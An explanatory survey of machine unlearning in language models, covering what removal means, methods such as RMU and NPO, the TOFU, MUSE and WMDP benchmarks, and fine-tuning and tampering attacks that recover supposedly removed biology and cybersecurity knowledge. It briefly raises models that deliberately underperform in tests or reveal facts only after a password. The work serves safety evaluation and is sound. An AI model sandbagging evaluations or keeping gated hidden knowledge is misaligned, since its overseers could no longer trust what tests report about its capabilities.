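# Testing whether knowledge has been removed from a language model's weights: recovery by fine-tuning, quantization and other weight changes

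## Knowledge, weights and unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some of what it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, want this because a model can memorise private details, reproduce copyrighted books or contain information that would help someone build a weapon. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also lets people demand the deletion of their data. Training a new model without the unwanted text would remove the knowledge, but it costs too much to repeat for every request, so researchers have looked for cheaper edits. Many of these edits stop a model from showing the chosen knowledge, but the knowledge may still be in the model. A demanding test is to train the model a little more, or store its numbers less precisely, and then check whether the knowledge comes back.

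### How a model stores what it knows

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A typical unlearning experiment uses a model with seven or eight billion weights. Training begins with random weights and runs through text. At each step, the training program measures the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The program then calculates how to change each weight slightly to lower the loss, and makes those changes. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the *learning rate* sets the size of the changes.

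Training on a sentence about a treaty changes many of a model's weights, and training on a sentence about a recipe changes many of the same ones, because nothing in gradient descent reserves separate weights for each fact. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes individual facts as entangled with other things the model has learned, so an edit aimed at one fact can disturb others. In *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), making a model unlearn some invented authors made its answers about other invented authors much worse and its answers about real authors somewhat worse, but barely changed its answers about general world facts.

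*Pretraining* is the first, long training run, over text from much of the web. *Fine-tuning* continues from the finished weights on a much smaller dataset, with the same kind of step. It can add new facts quickly. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, for five passes over 4,000 questions and answers about authors they had invented. Its score on ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The starting score was above zero even though the model knew nothing about the invented authors, because an answer that repeats the author's name and the question's phrasing already overlaps with the correct one. Nearly all unlearning methods also use fine-tuning, with an unusual loss in place of the ordinary one, and many testers use it to try to bring the knowledge back.

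### The forget set and the model that never saw it

An unlearning experiment starts with an *original model*, the model before any unlearning. The experimenter divides its data into a *forget set*, whose influence the unlearning method should remove, and a *retain set*, whose influence it should preserve. The method then produces an unlearned model, whose *utility* is how well it performs on everything outside the forget set.

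The target for unlearning is usually the *retrained reference*, a model trained from scratch in the same way as the original but without the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

The reference model scores above zero. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one on a set of retained news articles and asked it about other articles it had never seen. It scored 33.1 out of 100 on word overlap, against 63.9 for the original model. Some of the 33.1 is the wording effect again, and some is presumably good guessing. Gradient ascent, the crudest of the unlearning methods, brought the score down to 0.0. This is a worse result than 33.1, because a model that had never read the articles would not score zero. The unlearned model also scored 0.0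 on the articles it should have kept.

Lee and colleagues and Maini and colleagues each produced their "retrained" model by fine-tuning, not by pretraining again. They started from a base model that had never been trained on the data and fine-tuned it once with the forget set and once without, which takes little compute. For facts that a model learned in pretraining, a true reference would require a second pretraining run, which hardly anyone can afford.

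### The standard methods

Most methods minimise a weighted sum of two losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The first penalises knowledge of the forget set, the second penalises loss of performance on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first.

*Gradient ascent* has only the first term and runs ordinary training backwards. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. Gradient ascent then minimises the average log-probability of the correct answers in the forget set:

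$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This loss has no lower bound, and an answer keeps changing the weights about as much as before even after the model gives it a very low probability. Zhang and colleagues found that utility quickly dropped to zero and the outputs became gibberish.

*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a version with the loss $-L(\text{forget}) + \alpha L(\text{retain})$, where $L$ is the normal training loss. When $\alpha$ is zero, this is the same as gradient ascent.

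*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but lets the push fade. Its loss compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{\text{orig}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the gradient fades; as it goes to zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For each example, NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{orig}}^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the drift away from the original model grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas with gradient ascent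 it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Even so, in tests by Lee and colleagues, NPO on its own ended with zero utility on both news and books. In practice, people add a retain term, either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions there.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works inside the network. As text passes through a model, each layer hands the next a list of numbers, the layer's representation of that text. RMU picks one layer and trains the model so that forget-set text produces something close to a fixed random vector there, while retain-set text produces what it always did:

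$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{orig}}(x)\right\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the representation, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets how far to push the representation along $u$. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach. One version of the paper calls it CUT and uses a "novice" direction computed from prompts, while later work, such as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), calls it RMU and uses the random vector. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough, which leaves the weights in every other layer unchanged.

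The other methods also make only small changes to the weights, for a different reason. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that unlearning experiments use very small learning rates to protect utility. The rate on MUSE, for instance, is $10^{-5}$, whereas the training of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 peaked at $3\times10^{-4}$. According to the paper, the unlearned model's weights therefore end up very close to the original's.

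### The test sets

TOFU, a dataset by Maini and colleagues, contains profiles of 200 fictional authors generated by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers for each. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Besides ROUGE, Maini and colleagues measure a *truth ratio*, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, each adjusted for length. For example, the right answer says that the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer with the same wording says she writes romance. A ratio well below one means that the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, whatever text it generates. A statistical test then compares the ratios across the whole forget set with those of the retrained reference, and its p-value is the *forget quality*. Zhang,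 Lin and colleagues count a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, but it means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models on this one measure.

MUSE uses real text from news and books. The news text is BBC articles published after August 2023, split into a forget set and a retain set. For books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them. MUSE uses ROUGE to measure whether the model continues a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. It also measures whether an attacker could tell that the forget set was in the training data. The base models had not seen the material. Llama-2, used for news, was released before the articles were published, and the model used for books was chosen because its pretraining data excluded the novels.

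WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of around 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are called proxies because experts wrote them about knowledge close to the dangerous kind and removed sensitive material. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The method never trains on the questions; the forget set is a separate collection of related documents. Li and colleagues used their own method to lower the score of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although its scores on the virology and computer security parts fell much further. The cybersecurity questions give only a coarse measure of removal for this model, since its original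 score was less than 18 points above guessing.

### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

TOFU and MUSE fine-tune a model on the knowledge to be removed, as *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) notes, while WMDP tests existing models on what they learned in pretraining. This difference affects how far a result generalizes. Facts added by fine-tuning can be removed simply by going back to the base model, but there is no earlier version to return to when the facts were learned in pretraining.

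Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, directly compared the unlearning of pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in models that take images as well as text. They ran NPO with identical settings on real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, and on invented ones, which they had fine-tuned in. The fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. The gap may not be the same size in text-only models. But Deeb and Roger, who worked with text and compared the dates of real twentieth-century events with randomly generated birthdays, also warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. *SoK* (2025), another survey, notes that fine-tuned models tend to forget under further training anyway, so the unlearning method may explain only part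 of a drop in knowledge.

WMDP avoids these problems but has no retrained reference model. None of the three sets combines realistic knowledge with a clean comparison model.

### When a model stops answering

In one method, Maini and colleagues trained a model to reply "I do not know the answer", or some variant of it, to every question about the authors it was meant to forget. If the training works, the model fails all of those questions, as would a model that was never trained on facts about those authors. Scores on these questions therefore can't distinguish the two models, even though nothing in the first model's training objective required the facts to be removed.

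Checking the probability a model gives the true answer, and not only the answer it prints, helps somewhat. Maini and colleagues describe an illusion of forgetting in which the model prints a wrong answer but gives the true one the same probability as before. Rewording the questions can expose more. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of "unlearned" models tenfold. There is a reason to expect this with NPO. Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of the exact answer raises the probability of other outputs, and Shankar and colleagues report that these include rewordings of the same content.

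Even a model that passes these checks may still hold the knowledge, because its answers alone don't show whether it has lost a fact or only stopped giving it. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right option from the network's internal activity. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that their method, RMU, does more than hide the knowledge. Deeb and Roger argue instead that a probe can find what is active while the model reads a question but is too weak to find what is stored in the weights, and that people have used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a safeguard) to get the knowledge out of RMU models in which probes found little. RMU's loss also trains the internal activity on text about the targeted knowledge to be uninformative, so probes would probably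 find little whether or not the facts were gone.

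## What a claim of removal says

Whether RMU removed biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B or only hid it depends partly on what "removed" means. Researchers use at least four definitions, and the same model can meet one without meeting another.

### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger define removal by comparing the real case with one in which the fact is different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had instead been founded in 1949, every training document gave that year, and the developer trained the model and unlearned the fact in exactly the same way. If the method removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. They would still differ slightly because training involves random choices, but nobody could work out the true year from the weights.

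Treat the answer as a random variable $Y$ with two values. The trained weights $\theta$ depend on $Y$, and $U$ is the unlearning method. Removal then means

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely at the outset, there is one bit of uncertainty about $Y$. Weights that settle the question carry one bit about it, and weights that leave the odds even carry none. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, covers the cases in between. If someone can use the weights to pick the right year 90% of the time, for example, the weights carry at least 0.53 bits.

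The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out most years as its founding date, so Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to choices like 1948 or 1949. Nobody can measure the quantity directly, because that would mean training many models on altered histories. They instead estimate it from accuracy over many facts. High accuracy means the information must be in the weights, but accuracy near chance means only that there is probably little of it.

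Some later work measures mutual information in a model's hidden representations rather than in its weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a hidden representation can carry any amount of information about an answer even when the output carries none. A model's last step turns the representation into a score for each token and the scores into probabilities. If moving the representation in some direction adds the same constant to every score, the probabilities stay the same, so anything stored along that direction doesn't affect the output. In one of the paper's examples, a model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year of Elton John's stag party, but a decoder trained on one of its later layers produced the right answer, 2005. This is good evidence against trusting outputs, but finding nothing in the representations would be weaker evidence of removal,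 as with linear probes.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also look at representations, but their $Y$ is whether a text belonged to the forget set. They split the information about $Y$ into a part found only in the original model and a part shared by the original and unlearned models, which they call residual knowledge. This measure may suit a deletion request under data protection law. Deeb and Roger argue that it is the wrong quantity for misuse, because the risk depends on whether the model knows a fact, not on whether a particular document was in its training data.

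### The best attack on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger also give a definition that someone can try to test. Developers list independent facts that the method should remove and split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. The method unlearns both. An attacker gets the unlearned weights and the facts in $T$, and tries to recover the held-out facts in $V$. The best unlearning method is then

$$U^*=\operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

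For each method and attack, this averages the accuracy on $V$ after the attack over random splits. A method's score is its average under the most successful attack, and the method with the lowest score ranks first.

Nobody can compute the maximum, because it covers every possible attack. Deeb and Roger instead used one attack, fine-tuning on $T$, which recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on pretrained facts. A test with one attack therefore gives a lower bound on what the best attacker could recover. The formula also has no term for utility, so a model with random weights would be a perfect solution. In their main results, Deeb and Roger count only unlearning runs that reduce accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. A tester has to choose that limit as well as the facts and the attacks.

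In a stricter test, the adversary receives either the unlearned model or a retrained reference and has to tell which it is. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) call a method successful if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than chance, even with access to the original model and all the data. Every existing method they tried on a small image classifier failed. But an adversary can tell the two models apart without learning anything about the forgotten data. For example, an RMU model whose internal activity turns to noise on biology text would be easy to recognise, however much knowledge of biology remained in its weights.

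### Comparison with a retrained model

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, use the retrained reference differently. They give the unlearned model and the reference the same fine-tuning, on the retain set plus some of the forget set, and then test both on the rest of the forget set. The unlearned model passes if it scores no higher than the reference:

$$\text{Accuracy}_V\big(F_D(M_{\text{unlearned}})\big)\le \text{Accuracy}_V\big(F_D(M_{\text{reference}})\big)$$

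Here $F_D$ is fine-tuning on the data $D$, and $V$ is the part of the forget set left out of $D$.

The experiments used image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set, which gave a reference model for comparison. When the forget set was unusual pictures of aeroplanes, the reference model classified about half of them correctly, and fine-tuning it on the retain set alone did not change that. Several unlearned models also started near 50% but rose to nearly 100% after the same fine-tuning. Ordinary pictures would not have revealed this difference, because the reference model recognised almost all of them without having been trained on them.

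The relative and informational definitions can give different results. Suppose the forget set is a single article about the WHO, and a thousand other documents also give the founding year. The retrained reference would answer 1948, so an unlearned model that answers 1948 meets the relative definition even though its weights still contain the fact. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about retraining in general. Retraining removes the influence of data that someone can identify and take out, but the model may still infer much the same content from the remaining data. The paper's example is a model that can draw something like Spiderman after its developer has deleted every copyrighted picture of him.

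So the tester has to decide which documents count as the forget set before there can be a reference. This is easy for a list of pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that for knowledge of how to make a bioweapon, it is hard to draw a line between forbidden and permitted biology or to find every document from which the model learned the forbidden part.

### The cost of getting it back

Another approach is to report how much training it takes to reach a set score on the forgotten material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with models of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned each model on an even mix of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. The model unlearned with RMU reached that loss in 50 steps, which included 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained without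 the biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million.

The last two figures matter because any model will learn biology with enough training on it. Without them, relearning in 50 steps could mean either that the knowledge was still there or that the model learned it quickly from scratch. Deeb and Roger identify the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with measuring relearning time. After RMU, the model needed only about 15% as much biology text as one never trained on those articles, so most of what it had learned from them was probably still there. However, the models were small, and loss is only a proxy for the ability to answer questions.

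The amount of training needed to recover knowledge also depends on the training procedure. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the knowledge returned after enough passes over the data for every removal method tested on TOFU, so the only remaining question is how fast. But with plain gradient descent in place of the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), one pass recovered nothing from any model, including models that still held the knowledge. A statement such as "recovery takes 13 million tokens" therefore means little without the data, the settings and the target score.

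### What a recovery test can prove

The informational definition implies a limit on every recovery test. Write $W$ for the unlearned weights and $D$ for the tester's data. The tester may fine-tune, round the weights or do anything else with them, and ends up with an answer $\hat Y$. By the data-processing inequality, no processing of $W$ and $D$ can add information about $Y$ that they did not already contain:

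$$I(\hat Y;Y)\;\le\; I(W,D;Y)\;=\;I(W;Y)+I(D;Y\mid W)$$

If the knowledge has been removed, the first term on the right is zero. The second term is zero if the data add no information about $Y$ once the weights are known. When both terms are zero, the answer is statistically independent of the truth, so the tester can do no better than always choosing the most likely option, which is right half the time for the WHO question. This holds however much compute the tester uses, because the argument makes no assumptions about compute.

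A score reliably above guessing shows that the weights still carried the fact, as long as the training data didn't reveal it. If the tester trains on a document that gives the founding year, the model could have learned the year from that document, so a correct answer isn't evidence that the weights still carried it.

Removal has to hold for the whole set of facts jointly, so checking the definition one question at a time is not enough. For example, an unlearning method could toss one coin and, on heads, swap the right and wrong answers to all of a thousand two-way questions. The weights would then carry no information about any single question, because the answer stored there is as likely to be wrong as right. But a tester who knows the true answer to one question can work out how the coin landed and recover the other 999 answers. The weights still carry 999 of the original 1,000 bits about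 the facts taken together.

A score that stays at chance after fine-tuning does not prove that the facts were removed, only that the procedures tried did not recover them. Deeb and Roger expect that their test could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network, since undoing the hiding of some would not undo the rest. Another concern, from the discussion under Roger (2024), *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, is that a model could give the facts only after a password and resist fine-tuning without it.

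Encryption is the extreme case, and it is more deliberate than anything the standard unlearning methods do. Someone could encrypt thousands of bits of facts with a 128-bit key, store the result in the weights and throw away the key. The weights would still carry all but 128 bits of the information, yet no feasible attack would recover any of it. Such a model would pass any practical test of how hard the information is to recover, even though it fails the informational definition of removal.

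### Why test the weights

The most direct reason to test removal by changing the weights is that other people may be able to change them. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private. Private weights can also leak. A developer who has only tried prompts has not tested whether the knowledge can be recovered by changing the weights.

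Testing the weights may also help with models that people can reach only through prompts, because no tester can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare such testing to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove the knowledge behind WMDP's biology questions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions from each method. Adding a model released by another team gave them 65 models, on which they ran eleven attacks. Five attacks searched for prompts, and the other six changed the model itself by disturbing its internal activity, pruning weights, or fine-tuning either all the weights or a small set of added ones (LoRA).

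The table gives their results for the best version from each method. The first three columns are accuracy on the biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The last column is a grade for open-ended answers.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model | Answer quality (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
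| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR resisted the attacks, but its models could barely write fluent text.

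Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers, including some from the forget set, so the attacks could in principle have taught the models something new. All 65 models came from one that had already learned the biology, so none could serve as a control. Still, 128 short passages seem far too few to teach a model the answers to a broad set of biology questions.

Che and colleagues also tested whether attacks that change the model predict how well prompt attacks work. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also did at least as well as attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen. They then used four attacks to predict the worst result from other prompt attacks. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include attacks that change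 the model.

This supports using fine-tuning as a cautious upper estimate. Fine-tuning is less useful for predicting how well prompt attacks will actually do. For representation rerouting, the best prompt attack reached 28%, while the best attack on the model reached 66%. The 65 models are also far from independent, since they are variants of one model made in eight main ways. *TamperBench* (2026) has since packaged a similar range of attacks as a toolkit that runs from a single script, which should make such comparisons easier to repeat on other models.

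### Whether removal is more than safety needs

Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removal. If a developer keeps the weights private and no prompt can extract the dangerous facts, it may not matter that the weights still contain them. On this view, the developer should aim to make the knowledge hard enough to reach, and a model that fails a fine-tuning test could still be safe to offer as a service.

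They reply that "hard enough" is difficult to measure. A tester can only try some of the possible prompts, and people have broken defences that had held up well against automated attacks. Difficulty is also hard to measure in training steps. Deeb and Roger tested a version of representation noising, a method meant to make fine-tuning harder, and found that a wider search over learning rates recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did. Roger adds that fine-tuning should also work on a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, while prompting may not.

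A commenter on Roger's post raised a different doubt. Suppose someone cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model and left a Harry Potter-shaped hole. A little fine-tuning on related text might restore the knowledge, and the test would then count the information as having been there. Someone replied in the thread that if the hole is so easy to fill, a person misusing the model might be able to fill it too. That is persuasive about safety, but whether it settles the doubt about information depends on the kind of fact removed. What is left in the model could help it reconstruct the plot of a novel, but can't supply a random birthday unless it still encodes the date.

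I think the reply is strongest for models with public weights, where fine-tuning is something attackers can simply do.

For a model that stays on a company's servers, the case depends on the link between fine-tuning and prompts. Most of the evidence for that link comes from Che and colleagues' variants of a single model.

Removing knowledge may also not be enough to make a model safe. A model with no memorised virology can still use a virology paper pasted into the prompt, and Roger expects models to get better at rediscovering missing facts as they become more capable. Barez, Fu and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), single out knowledge with both good and bad uses as a limit on the whole approach. Roger gives the example of a developer who wants a model to help students with hacking exercises but not help criminals break into computers. Both groups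 need the same knowledge, so removing it would also stop the model from helping the students.

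## Fine-tuning on some forgotten facts and testing others

In Deeb and Roger's test, Retraining on T, the tester collects facts that the model knows and that cannot be inferred from one another, and applies an unlearning method to all of them. The tester then fine-tunes the model on a random majority of the facts (T) and measures its accuracy on the rest (V).

This design distinguishes revealing a fact from teaching it. Suppose the facts are the birth years of invented people, such as Aidan Li (1965) and Alla Nelles (1936). Fine-tuning on Li's year gives the model no information about Nelles's. If the model gets most of the birth years in V wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, those years must already have been in the weights, and fine-tuning only undid whatever kept the model from giving them. This can work because the unlearning method treated all the facts alike, so training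 that reverses its effect on T often reverses it on V too.

When the facts are independent, the tester can also fine-tune on hundreds of them for several passes. Fine-tuning on more than a few related facts risks teaching the model the answers to the test.

### The first results

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | Source of the knowledge | Retain set |
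|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major twentieth-century events | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Exam questions in ten groups of subjects | Pretraining | Five of the ten groups |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, without overlapping ones | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | Some of the MMLU groups |

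Each dataset had five splits of 157 questions. Four of them, 628 questions in all, made up T, and the fifth was V. For MMLU, each split covered a different group of subjects, so T and V had no subjects in common.

Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning, which GPT-4o wrote from the questions, and four-option multiple choice for fine-tuning and the final measurement. They wanted the methods to remove facts and not just the ability to answer in one format. They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method they call random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences stating each wrong option, all within their limit of a 5% drop in retained accuracy.

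They fine-tuned on T for six passes at each of six learning rates and kept the best score on V. They then repeated everything with a different split as V. The two runs together give 314 test questions, so the sampling error is at most about 5.5 percentage points either way.

Their main measure is the *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after fine-tuning on } T}$$

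The original model gets the same fine-tuning because training on T can raise any model's score on V, for example by teaching it the format. A model with none of the knowledge would still have a recovery rate well above zero, because it would guess a quarter of the answers correctly.

On the three pretrained datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger turned up RMU on Years until accuracy on retained knowledge dropped to 25%, accuracy on V after fine-tuning was still high. The facts often came back even when the unlearning had no retain term, so preserving utility can't be what kept them in the weights. In case their own implementation of RMU was at fault, they also tested the Zephyr-7B model that RMU's inventors had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

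### Facts added by fine-tuning

For the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answer were below 35%. Since the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, models unlearned with these two methods got about a third of the questions right after training on T. That is not far above the 31.2% that a model never taught the birthdays reached after the same training. The two methods seem to have removed most of the birthday knowledge that fine-tuning had added.

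Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easy to reverse. That is plausible, but birthdays differ from historical dates in other ways. For example, each birthday appeared in only a handful of training sentences, whereas the founding date of the WHO appears in many documents and contexts. One dataset isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

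The result is also sensitive to small flaws in the dataset. In an early version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and fine-tuning on T recovered the birthdays for all three methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result reversed for two of the methods. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, which Roger posted before the correction, still contains the old finding that no technique came close to halving the accuracy on any of the four datasets.

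Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, used the same datasets and proportions and found much more recovery. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent cut accuracy on the birthdays from 99.3% to 23.5%, and fine-tuning on T raised it to 87.2%. Gradient difference lowered accuracy only to 64.9%, so the 80.2% measured after fine-tuning is little evidence about recovery. On Zephyr-7B, gradient difference worked better, with accuracy of 32.5% before fine-tuning and 46.5% after. The results may differ from Deeb and Roger's because the unlearning settings were different, or because of the duplicate names if Guo and colleagues used the early dataset.

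Testing on facts the model learned in pretraining is safer, so *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) left out TOFU and MUSE.

### Facts hidden separately

The test could miss facts that are each hidden separately, so Deeb and Roger tried to build a model with facts hidden that way. They froze the second half of the network's layers and fine-tuned the first half on birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze the first half and used gradient difference on the second half to unlearn the birthdays. This did not change the weights that had been trained on the birthdays, so the facts were still there.

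The retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays. To do well on both sets, the model had to stop giving particular people's birthdays while still giving everyone else's. After many attempts, the best model scored 35% on the people it was meant to forget and 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on T quickly brought the 35% back to 83%, without repeated attempts.

This is encouraging, though the hiding still came from one training run on one half of the network. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, designed a method meant to suppress different groups of facts separately. They split the forget set into groups, say A, B and C. They first unlearn A while retaining B and C, then unlearn A and B while retaining C, and finally unlearn all three. They expect each stage to add a separate suppression mechanism. Training on C should then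 remove only the mechanism from the last stage, which covers all three groups, and leave the earlier suppression of A in place.

They first tested the idea on a small classifier of points in a plane, using two groups, A and B. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, it rose only from 1% to 30%. Retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96%, so the protection worked in only one direction. They found the same one-way protection with RMU on Zephyr-7B, where they fine-tuned on every combination of groups except the full set.

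A tester who had only C would therefore underestimate how much of A remained. But in these experiments T always consisted of whole groups. If the tester draws T at random from all the facts, it will contain some from A, B and C, and fine-tuning on it would probably undo every layer. This is a good reason to split at random and to repeat the test with several splits.

The format of the fine-tuning data also affects how much knowledge is recovered. Qian and colleagues recovered about 5% more from ordinary RMU models by training on plain text instead of multiple-choice questions. For layered RMU, the gain was 10% when they trained on later groups and tested earlier ones. But Deeb and Roger had found that multiple choice worked best, with the loss taken over the question, the letter and the answer, so it is worth trying both formats.

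### Choosing the facts

A model can't recover facts it never knew, so the tester should drop those facts first. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, discarded the questions on which Llama-3.1-8B did worse than guessing. That left 144 of 189 biology questions and 203 of 298 cybersecurity questions.

The wrong options should be as plausible as the right one. In the Years dataset, the question about when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so a rough idea of the period isn't enough to pick the right answer.

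It is harder to make sure the facts are independent. Juan Carlos became king two days after Franco died, so if T contained the year of Franco's death, a model that knew some Spanish history could work out the year of the accession. A large question set will contain many links like this, and some are hard to spot.

Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP heavily because it has near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and batches of questions from one template that test a skill, such as working out which input makes a function return a given value. They removed the skill questions by searching for keywords. They then used a language model's numerical representations of the text to find questions or answers that were too similar, and checked pairs just below the cutoff by hand. They kept only 785 of 3,260 questions, and most of those they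 removed were not really duplicates. Even so, in one of the closest remaining pairs, both questions are about misleading a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, and knowing one answer might help a little with the other.

Wording can also leak answers. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose after fine-tuning, compared with one of the seven other questions they examined. A model could learn from T to favour long answers, which would raise its score on V without any hidden knowledge. The numbers are small, but comparing option lengths is easy and worth doing on any multiple-choice set.

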